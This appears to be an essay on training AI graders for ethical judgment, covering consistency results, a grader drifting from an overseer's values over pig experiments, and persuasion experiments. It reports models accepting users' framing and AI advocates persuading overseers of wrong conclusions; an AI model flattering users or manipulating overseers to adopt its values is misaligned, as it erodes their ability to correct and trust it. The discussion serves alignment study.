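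A model can also become consistent without learning anything about ethics. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues put four arbitrary examples in the original model's prompt, its verdicts on ambiguous cases changed with the order only 4.3% of the time, less often than after training. But with those examples, the model accepted the user's framing in 81.4% of the advice posts. The trained model's consistency also did not extend to judging human-written arguments. Its preference between them changed with the order 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9% before training.

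Some inconsistency may be appropriate when two duties are almost evenly matched, since a thoughtful overseer might lean one way today and the other way tomorrow. A grader that always gives the same answer would not reflect how close the question is, and a policy would learn to treat the question as settled.

The reward did not test whether a verdict was right. The model compared Kantian arguments only with other Kantian arguments, and did the same for utilitarian ones, so it never had to decide which framework should prevail. A well-made argument for a bad choice could win a comparison. Reflective equilibrium requires more than this kind of consistency, because a person's conclusions must also fit their other judgments. Bentham's Bulldog similarly concedes that reflection might only make a superintelligent AI's beliefs more coherent, so an AI that started from the wrong place could remain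 wrong.

### When the grader and the overseer disagree

Suppose a grader simulates an overseer's extended deliberation and starts penalizing any output that helps plan painful experiments on pigs, although the overseer approves of such experiments. The change may correct an error in her thinking or depart from her values.

Which of these is possible depends on what moral values are. In a November 2025 discussion, Dai pointed out that if objective moral truths exist, an AI should follow those instead of human values, whereas if people can't be wrong about their values, they need no help thinking about them. Designing an AI on either assumption could be disastrous if the assumption is false. Following the overseer also carries risk. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause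 a catastrophe as prevent one.

The grader's reasons can help distinguish the two possibilities. If they rely on a finding about how pigs feel pain, someone can check the finding. If they cite her opposition to the same experiment on dogs, and the grader finds no relevant difference, they rest on something she already believes, and she has reason to treat the change as a correction. If the grader simply gives animal pain more weight than she does, it has replaced her values with others. This test isn't decisive, because she could also remove the inconsistency by approving experiments on dogs, and some of what we now call moral progress came from people giving more weight to suffering they had previously discounted.

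The overseer's agreement with the grader after hearing its case is good evidence only if a bad case would not have persuaded her. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, a change of mind after a debate was a sign that the first answer had been wrong, but a change of mind after hearing a single AI advocate was not. The researchers could tell only because they knew the right answers.

In the case of the pigs, a developer could have the model argue just as hard for the opposite conclusion. If the overseer would accept that conclusion too, her agreement mainly shows that the model is persuasive. Dai fears that AIs will become better at convincing people of plausible ideas than at making real progress in philosophy. Agreement among several models would not prove the conclusion right either, since models often share biases that people don't have.

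Rejecting every verdict that surprises people would prevent some drift but also prevent improvement. An interview on Forethought's podcast discusses how selecting against moral conclusions that seem weird to people could lock in something mediocre.

A developer can decide what to train on without first deciding who is right. As with disputed readings of a written policy, the developer could give the overseer the grader's argument and the best reply to it, and keep such prompts out of training until she has decided. She may decide wrongly, but she can revisit the question later.

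Carlsmith also suggests letting AIs reflect on their ethical views, and perhaps modify themselves, in a contained setting where researchers can observe them. That could show how far a model moves from its starting point before its verdicts affect any training. But neither precaution removes the problem of manipulation, because the grader still has to choose how to present its case to the overseer.
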